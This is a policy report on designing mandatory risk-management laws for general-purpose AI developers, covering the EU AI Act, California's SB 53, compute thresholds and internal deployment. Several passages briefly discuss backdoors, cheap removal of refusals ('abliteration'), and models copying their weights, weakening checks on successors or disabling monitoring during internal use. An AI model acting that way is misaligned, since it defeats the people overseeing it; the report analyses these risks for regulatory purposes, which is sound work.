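# Mandatory Risk Management for Developers of General-Purpose AI: How the Law Can Be Designed

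## What does it mean to make risk management a legal duty?

Under mandatory risk management, a statute requires a company to look for the serious harms its product could cause and to reduce them, for as long as the product is in use. Governments have applied this kind of regulation to food plants, mines, railways and chemical works. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and several US states have enacted laws that apply it, to varying degrees, to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

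Risk management began as a business practice. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, follows the international standard ISO 31000 in defining it as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". This definition doesn't mention government. Companies manage many risks without being legally required to, because failures cost them money. The case for a legal duty arises when a failure would mostly harm other people, because the company then has reason to do less than the public would want.

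### Models, systems and the people around them

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, adjusted step by step during training. A system is what a person uses. It combines the model with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to email or a database. For example, Claude, from the US company Anthropic, is a family of models, while the chat website Claude.ai is a system. A hospital tool that drafted letters by sending text to Claude would also be a system.

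In the hospital example, Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains the model. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses an AI system in its own activities. The clerk who types into the tool and the patient who asks it questions from home are both users. Often the tool comes from a software firm that built it on another company's model. The US laws on the most capable models ("frontier models") target the developer. Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, a business does not take on a developer's duties just by buying an ordinary AI application, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

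One reason to start with the developer is technical. Suppose training leaves a model able to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, or inclined to mislead the people who test it. Every product that runs on the model's weights inherits these properties. The software firm can add a filter and the hospital can restrict who logs in, but neither saw the training data or can do much about what the model learned from it. The same flaw can surface in a hospital, a bank and a power company at once. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, tell developers to look for such correlated failures, and warn that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model, may be impossible to remove. They would give each risk task to whichever organisation has the information or the ability to act on it,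 which for what happens in training is nearly always the developer.

Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It differs from misuse because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour, whatever its developers or users intended.

### The cycle, in a chicken plant

American food law provides a clear example of risk management as a legal duty. Federal inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to follow a procedure called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the procedure in detail.

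A plant that cooks chicken illustrates the steps of risk management. The staff identify hazards by drawing a flow chart of everything that happens to the meat after it arrives and asking what could go wrong at each stage. They analyse each hazard by judging how likely it is and how bad it would be. They then evaluate the risk against a limit. For the oven, where cooking should kill the bacteria, they set a minimum core temperature and check whether the process reaches it. If it does not, they reduce the risk by slowing the belt or buying a better oven. From then on they monitor the process by taking the temperature at stated intervals and writing it down. When a reading falls short, the plant must find the cause, prevent a repeat and keep the affected chicken off the market. The staff use what they learn to revise the plan, and the cycle starts again.

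The government supplies little of this. The plant chooses its own oven and even the temperature, and it needs no approval before it starts work. But inspectors can read the plan and all the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate.

Risk management by an AI developer follows the same pattern. The company lists the severe harms its model might cause or assist, tests the model for the abilities those harms would require, compares the results with an acceptance criterion (a level of risk above which it may not proceed), adds safeguards, and keeps monitoring the model after release. Barrett and colleagues group this work under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, four headings from a voluntary framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They want developers to use the results in "go/no-go decisions" before each major stage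 of development or deployment.

The comparison fails on measurement. A plant's core temperature is easy to read and a good proxy for what its operators care about, but nobody has an equally good way to measure a model's inclination to deceive. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep tracking important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. This is sensible advice, but an inspector would find it hard to verify that developers are following it.

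### Three ways to regulate a hazard

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation into three types by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based regulation specifies the measure, for example by requiring every plant to use a certain type of oven. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses the older word "prescriptive" for this type. Performance-based regulation specifies the outcome, such as a maximum bacterial count in the finished product, and leaves the method to the plant. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan and manage, as the 1996 food rules do. Coglianese and Lazer also count a rule that only makes companies disclose information as an elementary form of management-based regulation, provided the purpose is to change how managers behave and not just to inform the public.

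In their analysis, prescribing the measure works when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because the regulator can study the problem once and prescribe a solution. Prescribing the outcome works when the regulator can measure it cheaply. When firms differ, technology changes, and outcomes are hard to measure, both traditional tools fail. The best remaining option is to require the firms to do the planning, because they know their own processes.

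General-purpose AI fits that last description closely. A list of required safeguards can quickly go out of date. Language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, as Anthropic recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its 2026 safety policy, so a list written then would have covered a product that hardly exists any more. Anthropic tried writing such lists for its own future models and gave up on them as "overly rigid". Required outcomes are also hard to specify in a way that can be checked. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers, as a possible principle for regulators, that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Few people would object to it, but nobody could tell from a test result whether a company had complied. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) opposes outcome-based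 rules for AI because no universally accepted benchmarks exist and maximum freedom of method could end in catastrophe. Regulators also cannot judge the risk of the worst harms by counting past disasters, because the count stays at zero until the first one happens.

California's legislators left the design of risk management to the companies partly because the companies hold much of the expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Public bodies verify what the companies claim. The law should also produce evidence for later, more specific rules.

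This shows only that the other two types work badly, not that the third works for AI. The worry about giving developers too much freedom of method also applies to management-based rules, though less strongly, and Coglianese and Lazer note that it is ambiguous what counts as good management. Legislators also mix the types. Schuett reads the draft EU AI Act as requiring makers of high-risk systems to first meet specific requirements, including on data and human oversight, and then use risk management to deal with the remaining risk.

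A legislator who picks the third type still has to decide what to compel. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model of this choice. A firm pays a cost *C* to make a plan, and carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff *M*. The firm learns *M* only after making the plan, so it must decide whether to plan based on its expectation, *E(M)*. The government can attach an expected penalty *P₁* to not planning and another, *P₂*, to making a plan but not carrying it out.

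| The firm's position | What it does without a law | What the law must penalise |
|---|---|---|
| *E(M)* > *C*, *M* > 0 | Plans and carries out the plan | Nothing |
| *E(M)* < *C*, *M* > 0 | Never looks, so never finds the gain | Not planning (*P₁*) |
| *E(M)* > *C*, *M* < 0 | Plans, then shelves the plan | Not carrying it out (*P₂*) |
| *E(M)* < *C*, *M* < 0 | Nothing | Both (*P₁* and *P₂*) |

They think the last row is the most common. An example of the second row is a Massachusetts law that requires users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to carry them out. About 80% of surveyed facilities still reported carrying out at least some of their projects, though this figure is self-reported and "some" may be little. In the third row, the government penalises only the failure to carry out a plan. This makes planning itself risky for the firm, so managers may prefer not to look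 for risks or may hide what they find.

### One law for every sector

The food rules are sectoral, meaning that they apply to one industry. Lawyers call rules cross-sectoral, or horizontal, when they apply to a hazard in any industry. For example, the chemical accident rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted in 1992 binds pharmaceutical firms, oil companies and wastewater plants alike if they hold enough of a listed substance.

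The EU AI Act applies across sectors and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the high-risk level includes robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and the sorting of job applications. These levels depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no specific purpose, so the Act sets separate duties for the developers of such models. A purely sectoral approach would leave a gap, since a medical regulator can examine a hospital's tool but has no obvious authority over the company that trained the underlying model. A cross-sectoral law does overlap with the sectoral rules that remain, but the overlap can be manageable. Two US agencies regulated chemical accidents in such similar terms that they coordinated their programmes, and a firm could satisfy both with a single management system.

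### From promise to statute

AI companies wrote risk-management plans before most of these laws existed. These written plans, usually called safety frameworks, describe how a company will assess and reduce severe risks, and set the risk levels at which the company must act. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

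The best-known promise in any of them was Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the company's policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was conditional in principle. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, grants in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself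 in advance.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if the careful ones stop, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic moved protection of model weights against theft by the most capable states into this second group.

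Anthropic has kept part of its old promise. It says it will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. The company kept its existing safeguards and added public reports on overall risk every three to six months. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this adds no commitment because that freedom was never in doubt.

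Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise nobody will keep. They also report a second justification for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered very expensive safeguards or a halt, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is the problem in the third row of Coglianese and Lazer's table, though here the company's own policy created it.

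The episode strengthens the argument for law because, in that model, *M* for a costly safeguard depends on rivals. It is deeply negative for a company that acts alone, but much less so if its competitors must bear the same cost. A statute, unlike a company's promise, can require them to bear it. Anthropic's own policy names third-party governance of all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation, as the likely best route. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic ought to be lobbying harder for such rules.

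The EU and California had already legislated by February 2026, drawing on the companies' own frameworks, so Anthropic's change of policy cannot have caused those laws. A duty to write a plan and follow it does not settle how demanding the plan must be. It would stop a company from quietly ignoring its framework, but not, by itself, from openly adopting a looser one, which is roughly what Anthropic did. California may be moving towards firmer rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation that include safety and security standards.

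By late November 2026, three of the laws below applied and two more had fixed start dates. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the dates for the three US states, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* adds the later date for audits in Illinois. Congress was considering several bipartisan bills but, as Tam notes, had passed none.

| Law | Start date |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
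| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | January 2026 |
| South Korea, framework law on AI | 22 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

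## Which developers and models are covered, and from what moment?

A law on the most capable models needs a test to identify them. Legislators have used four: how much computation went into training, how large the company is, what the model can do, and whether an official has named it. They must also decide when the duty begins, which can be as early as the planning of the training run or as late as public release.

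### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a company uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its great advantage is that a company can estimate it before building anything. For many language models the estimate needs only two figures, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual formula:

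*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the company trains the model on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the weights, which gives the 6.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

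*C* ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

| Threshold | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose AI model |
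| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, SB 53 | Makes the model a frontier model |
| $500 million in annual revenue | California, SB 53 | Makes a frontier developer a "large" one |

A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation in one of the Commission's examples, training the model above would take 10,000 chips about 84 days. The Commission accepts either method if the company believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A model estimated at 3.6 × 10²⁵ would be above the European threshold even with an error of that size, but one estimated at 1.2 × 10²⁵ could be on either side.

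The EU counts cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning after the main training run and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission sensibly excludes safety testing, since counting it would give companies a reason to test less. It also excludes the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate (distillation). This exclusion is harder to defend, because the smaller model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to create.

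The Commission uses the lower European threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to interpret Article 3(63) of the Act, which defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure because its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profit research groups. The figure is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. Developers of general-purpose models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP must normally provide documentation and adopt a copyright policy, but have no duty to manage systemic risk.

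### What the count leaves out

Compute measures the effort that went into a model, and the relationship between effort and danger changes over time. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, because they let more companies pass 10²⁵ with unremarkable models, while better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous one. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so, and reports a proposal to move to 10²⁶ with periodic reviews. The official July 2026 text on the Commission's *Article 51* page still has 10²⁵.

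Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the European threshold doesn't account for this, and cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute to produce answers. The Commission's guidelines partly address reuse, because the compute behind any reused weights counts towards the total, but they don't address compute used to produce answers.

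The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warns that models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). The compute figures also come from the companies, so a regulator who doubts an estimate has no independent count to compare it with unless someone monitors the chips.

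### Revenue and spending

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is a company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

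The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and sell nothing, and it would then be a frontier developer with few duties. This is a particular weakness for loss of control, because a company without customers may be using its model mainly for its own research.

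The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, uses a company's spending, as well as compute and revenue, to determine coverage, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, defends the link to research spending as a way to protect start-ups. A spending criterion could also cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, depending on how the thresholds combine. By contrast, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act would apply a revenue threshold even to the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

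The bills also differ on who may change the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise them by rule, which would help if the law covered too many companies but not if dangerous models became cheap to train. Under a 2025 bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reports that the change would take effect only if Congress approved it.

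### Capability and official designation

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to meet the legal test in Article 51, which is whether it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model below the threshold can also meet this test, and its developer then has the full duties. But until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, it requires developers to notify it only about models that reach the compute thresholds, so it might have to find such a model itself.

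The test is relative to the most advanced models of the time, and the European Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. Suppose that a leading model of 2026 can give serious help to someone making a pathogen. A company that released an equally capable model in 2028 could argue that its model was no longer among the most advanced, although the pathogen would be just as dangerous. A relative test is useful for finding models whose risks nobody has studied yet, but it works poorly for a known danger that stays at the same level.

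A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute can contest the model's classification under Article 52, but must supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason for exemption. This is right, because a company that relies on filters to make a model safe is already managing a risk.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that capability alone is not enough and that a model must also pose systemic risk under Article 3(65). This means a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, and can spread at scale. Article 51 does not state this further condition, but Article 52(2) lets a developer show that a highly capable model "exceptionally"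 poses no systemic risk. The practical difference seems to be who carries the burden of proof, which the wording of Article 52 puts on the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, only one of which concerns compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk. Designation can correct the errors of a numerical threshold, but it is slow because an official must first learn that the model exists and then make the case for designating it.

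### Companies that modify a model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A software firm that fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of medical letters would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of that threshold. To reach it, the firm would need about five trillion tokens, and it would then have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for systemic risk. The Commission admits that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as forward-looking.

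The modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original model took. In that case, the Commission uses a third of the relevant general threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of existing models, puts the compute for its larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and concludes that it avoids the systemic-risk tier because this is below 10²⁵. That comparison is incomplete for a modifier, because if the original had no systemic risk and its compute was unknown, 4.6 × 10²³ would be well over the 3.3 × 10²² threshold, and the company would owe the ordinary duties for its modification.

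The one-third rule is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. The same work lists a trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, that used eight chips for 15 minutes. That is about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times below even the lowest of these thresholds. The fraction is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changes the model's systemic risk, a possibility that a modifier who checked only the compute would miss.

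### A protein model outside the definition

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A biologist gives a model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Act does not currently cover ESM3 but should. ESM3 does not produce human language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. A model that is not general-purpose cannot be classified under the Act as having systemic risk, however dangerous it is.

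The Act itself is less clear. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences as a type of input and output that the Commission may consider.

Qureshi and colleagues overstate the compute of the smallest version. They give it as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the 10²³ threshold, but their own numbers of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens yield about 6.5 × 10²¹ under the usual formula, some fifteen times below the threshold. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. The smallest version is the one anyone can download, and it appears to fail both the language test and the compute test, which makes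 the gap wider than they claim.

The evidence that models like ESM3 are dangerous is weaker than the evidence of a gap in coverage. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They describe these ratings as subjective and have not tested them in experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

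They propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or it could revise its guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that designation no longer depends on a model being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls. They consider designation the easiest short-term step. The Commission's guidelines leave room for it by allowing exceptions for general models that miss the criterion. But if several kinds of protein design count as a wide range of distinct tasks, it becomes harder to explain why models for weather or chess fall outside the definition. An amendment would avoid stretching the definition, but it would take much longer.

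### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify the model. The AI Act exempts them from some paperwork, including technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The European Commission sets strict conditions for this relief. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and the developer may not charge for access. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires large customers to buy a separate licence. The developer may place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

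None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk. A developer who releases the 400-billion-parameter model openly therefore has the same duty to manage risk as one who keeps the weights private. The duty is harder to fulfil after an open release, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them. The one-third rule shifts duties to large modifiers because, according to the Commission, the original developer could not reasonably foresee the change in risk. This implies that developers should also anticipate smaller modifications, such as the removal of refusals, before they publish the weights.

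### When the duty starts

The first European deadline can fall before training begins. A company has to reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects it to estimate compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to do so based on this estimate, before the model exists.

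The European Commission considers a model's life to begin when its training run starts, and expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life. Later versions by the same company count as the same model, so an update does not restart the process. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These early duties apply only to providers, and under Article 3 a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the EU market. A developer planning an EU release can work backwards from the release date to determine when the duties apply. The Act is much less clear about a model that the company keeps for itself.

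### Does the AI Act cover internal deployment?

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it. This may be permanent or a stage before release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025). In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment.

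His case for coverage rests on Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope:

- Point (a) covers companies that put an AI system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an internal coding tool seems to fit. This is his strongest argument, because the words "own use" describe the situation directly.
- Point (a) also covers placing a system on the market, meaning supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo suggests that this could include use in the company's own business. He concedes that it strains the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between the Act's two terms.
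- Point (b) covers deployers located in the EU. Staff in a Paris office who use an American company's internal system could qualify.
- Point (c) covers systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. An American company might run a research system at home and send the results to European colleagues.

All four arguments concern systems, while the duty to manage systemic risk attaches to models. Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, which provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work, so nearly every serious internal use involves a system. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly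 cover internal systems built on weak models and exempt those built on the most powerful.

But recital 97 also contains an exclusion, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion overrides the sentence he relies on. He also cites the Commission's guidelines, which list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But the full example covers only processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It supports covering some internal use and implies that the rest is exempt.

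Much therefore depends on the word "essential". Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has improved Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of Gemini. Google could argue that it sold Gemini before the agent existed and could do so again without it. A regulator could answer that a model which helps to train the next commercial model is part of how the company makes its product. The regulator's argument gets stronger as models take over more of the research.

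Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department has more than one purpose, and because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. To decide which research is exempt, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which regulates small experiments under controlled conditions more lightly. On that analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, while a system that improves a company's training methods would not. He recognises that the analogy is weak on scale, since scientific projects such as the Large Hadron Collider can be enormous. EU data protection law also defines scientific research more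 broadly, including technological development and privately funded work.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes this exemption and Article 3(63) to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Pistillo replies that Article 2(8) concerns work on a model before anybody deploys it, and that using a finished model for research is a different activity. The distinction is persuasive, but it does not remove the exclusion in recital 97.

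The Act probably covers internal systems that staff use in Europe. There is a reasonable case that it also covers internal models that a company's products depend on. A model is probably exempt if only researchers outside Europe use it and its output stays outside Europe. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the matter an open question, whereas *Beyond Training* simply refers to the Act's "internal-deployment carve-outs". Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

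### The Code and California

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to assess systemic risk during development as well as after release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they find the risk acceptable. They must also describe how they use the model to develop or oversee other models. For a model headed to the European market, the assessment therefore includes the period of internal use before release. But the Code is a way to comply with the AI Act and cannot extend the Act's scope. Pistillo notes that whether the Act covers a model that is only used internally is a separate question from what a developer must do before releasing a covered model.

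California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. It requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. They must also send catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, it cannot avoid that status by delaying release. The other main reporting duty, to publish a report on each new model, applies only when the developer makes the model available to third parties.

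California has the clearer rule on internal use, but the EU has the lower compute threshold. As a result, if the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used it only internally, SB 53 would not apply because the model is below its compute threshold, and the AI Act might not apply because the model never reached the market.

### Why release is too late for loss of control

Release is a natural time to check a model for misuse risks, because until then outsiders can reach it only by stealing it. But loss of control, which the European Commission lists among the systemic risks, could arise as soon as a company's own staff start using a model.

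Internal use may even be the more dangerous stage. A model that helps with AI research may need access to the company's code, computing resources and information about its safety mechanisms. It would need the same access to copy its own weights elsewhere or weaken the checks on its successor. Pistillo also reports a concern that models which design and train later models could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the result. If a company first assessed such a model shortly before release, the model might already have been working on the next one for months.

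A duty that starts with training is not enough by itself, because a half-trained model may show few of its eventual abilities. The first internal deployment is a better time for a full assessment, because the model is capable enough to test but has not yet received its permissions. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for the risks of internal deployment, but largely lets them decide when to test.

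## How does a broad legal duty become a requirement that can be checked?

Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act obliges the developer of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". An inspector could not audit a company against these words. Suppose two companies have each trained a 400-billion-parameter model. One spends an afternoon asking the model dangerous questions, writes two pages and adds a filter. The other tests for four months with outside specialists and postpones the release. Both have assessed and mitigated risks. To establish that the first company broke the law, the inspector would need to know which risks it had to look for and how thoroughly, how much risk it could leave in place, and what evidence it had to keep.

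Article 55(1)(a) requires model evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording looks more exact, but its precision depends on protocols that somebody else has to write.

The table below shows how the duty could become checkable for loss of control. Apart from the first row, the wording is invented.

| Level | Wording | What an inspector can check |
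|---|---|---|
| Statute | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Whether the company did anything at all |
| Code | Set a written acceptance criterion before testing the model for loss of control | Whether the criterion exists and when the company wrote it |
| Standard | Run 500 trials in a sealed copy of the company's network and count attempts to disable monitoring | The logs, and a repeat of the trials |
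| Company's own limit | No internal deployment after more than one such attempt | The count against the limit |

The requirements in the lower rows are easier to check, but there are more ways they can miss risks that the statute's vague wording covers. Five hundred trials might not reveal a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand, and a count of attempts to disable monitoring would not include a model that copied itself elsewhere.

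Governments have struggled to write rules that are both precise and legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have the least legal effect. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

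### Who supplies the detail

Legislators can leave the detail to a code of practice, a technical standard, a regulator or the courts. The choice affects who writes the requirement and what a company gains by following it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What following it achieves | Position for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Experts, with developers and others, convened by the Commission's AI Office | The company may use it to demonstrate compliance | In use since August 2025 |
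| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standards organisations | Presumption of conformity | None |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | European Commission | Presumption of conformity | None |
| Duty of reasonable care | Courts, after an accident | Evidence of care, which a court may reject | Depends on national or state law |

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission to one or more of the European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Their technical committees, which include many company employees, draft the text. The Commission then compares the draft with the request and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A model that conforms to the listed standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the duties the standard covers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*.

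If a company follows the standard, this presumption requires the Commission to show that the company's measures fall short, instead of requiring the company to persuade the Commission that they are good enough. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard covered tests for cyberattack capabilities but not loss of control, a company that followed it fully would still have to prove separately that it had managed the risk of loss of control.

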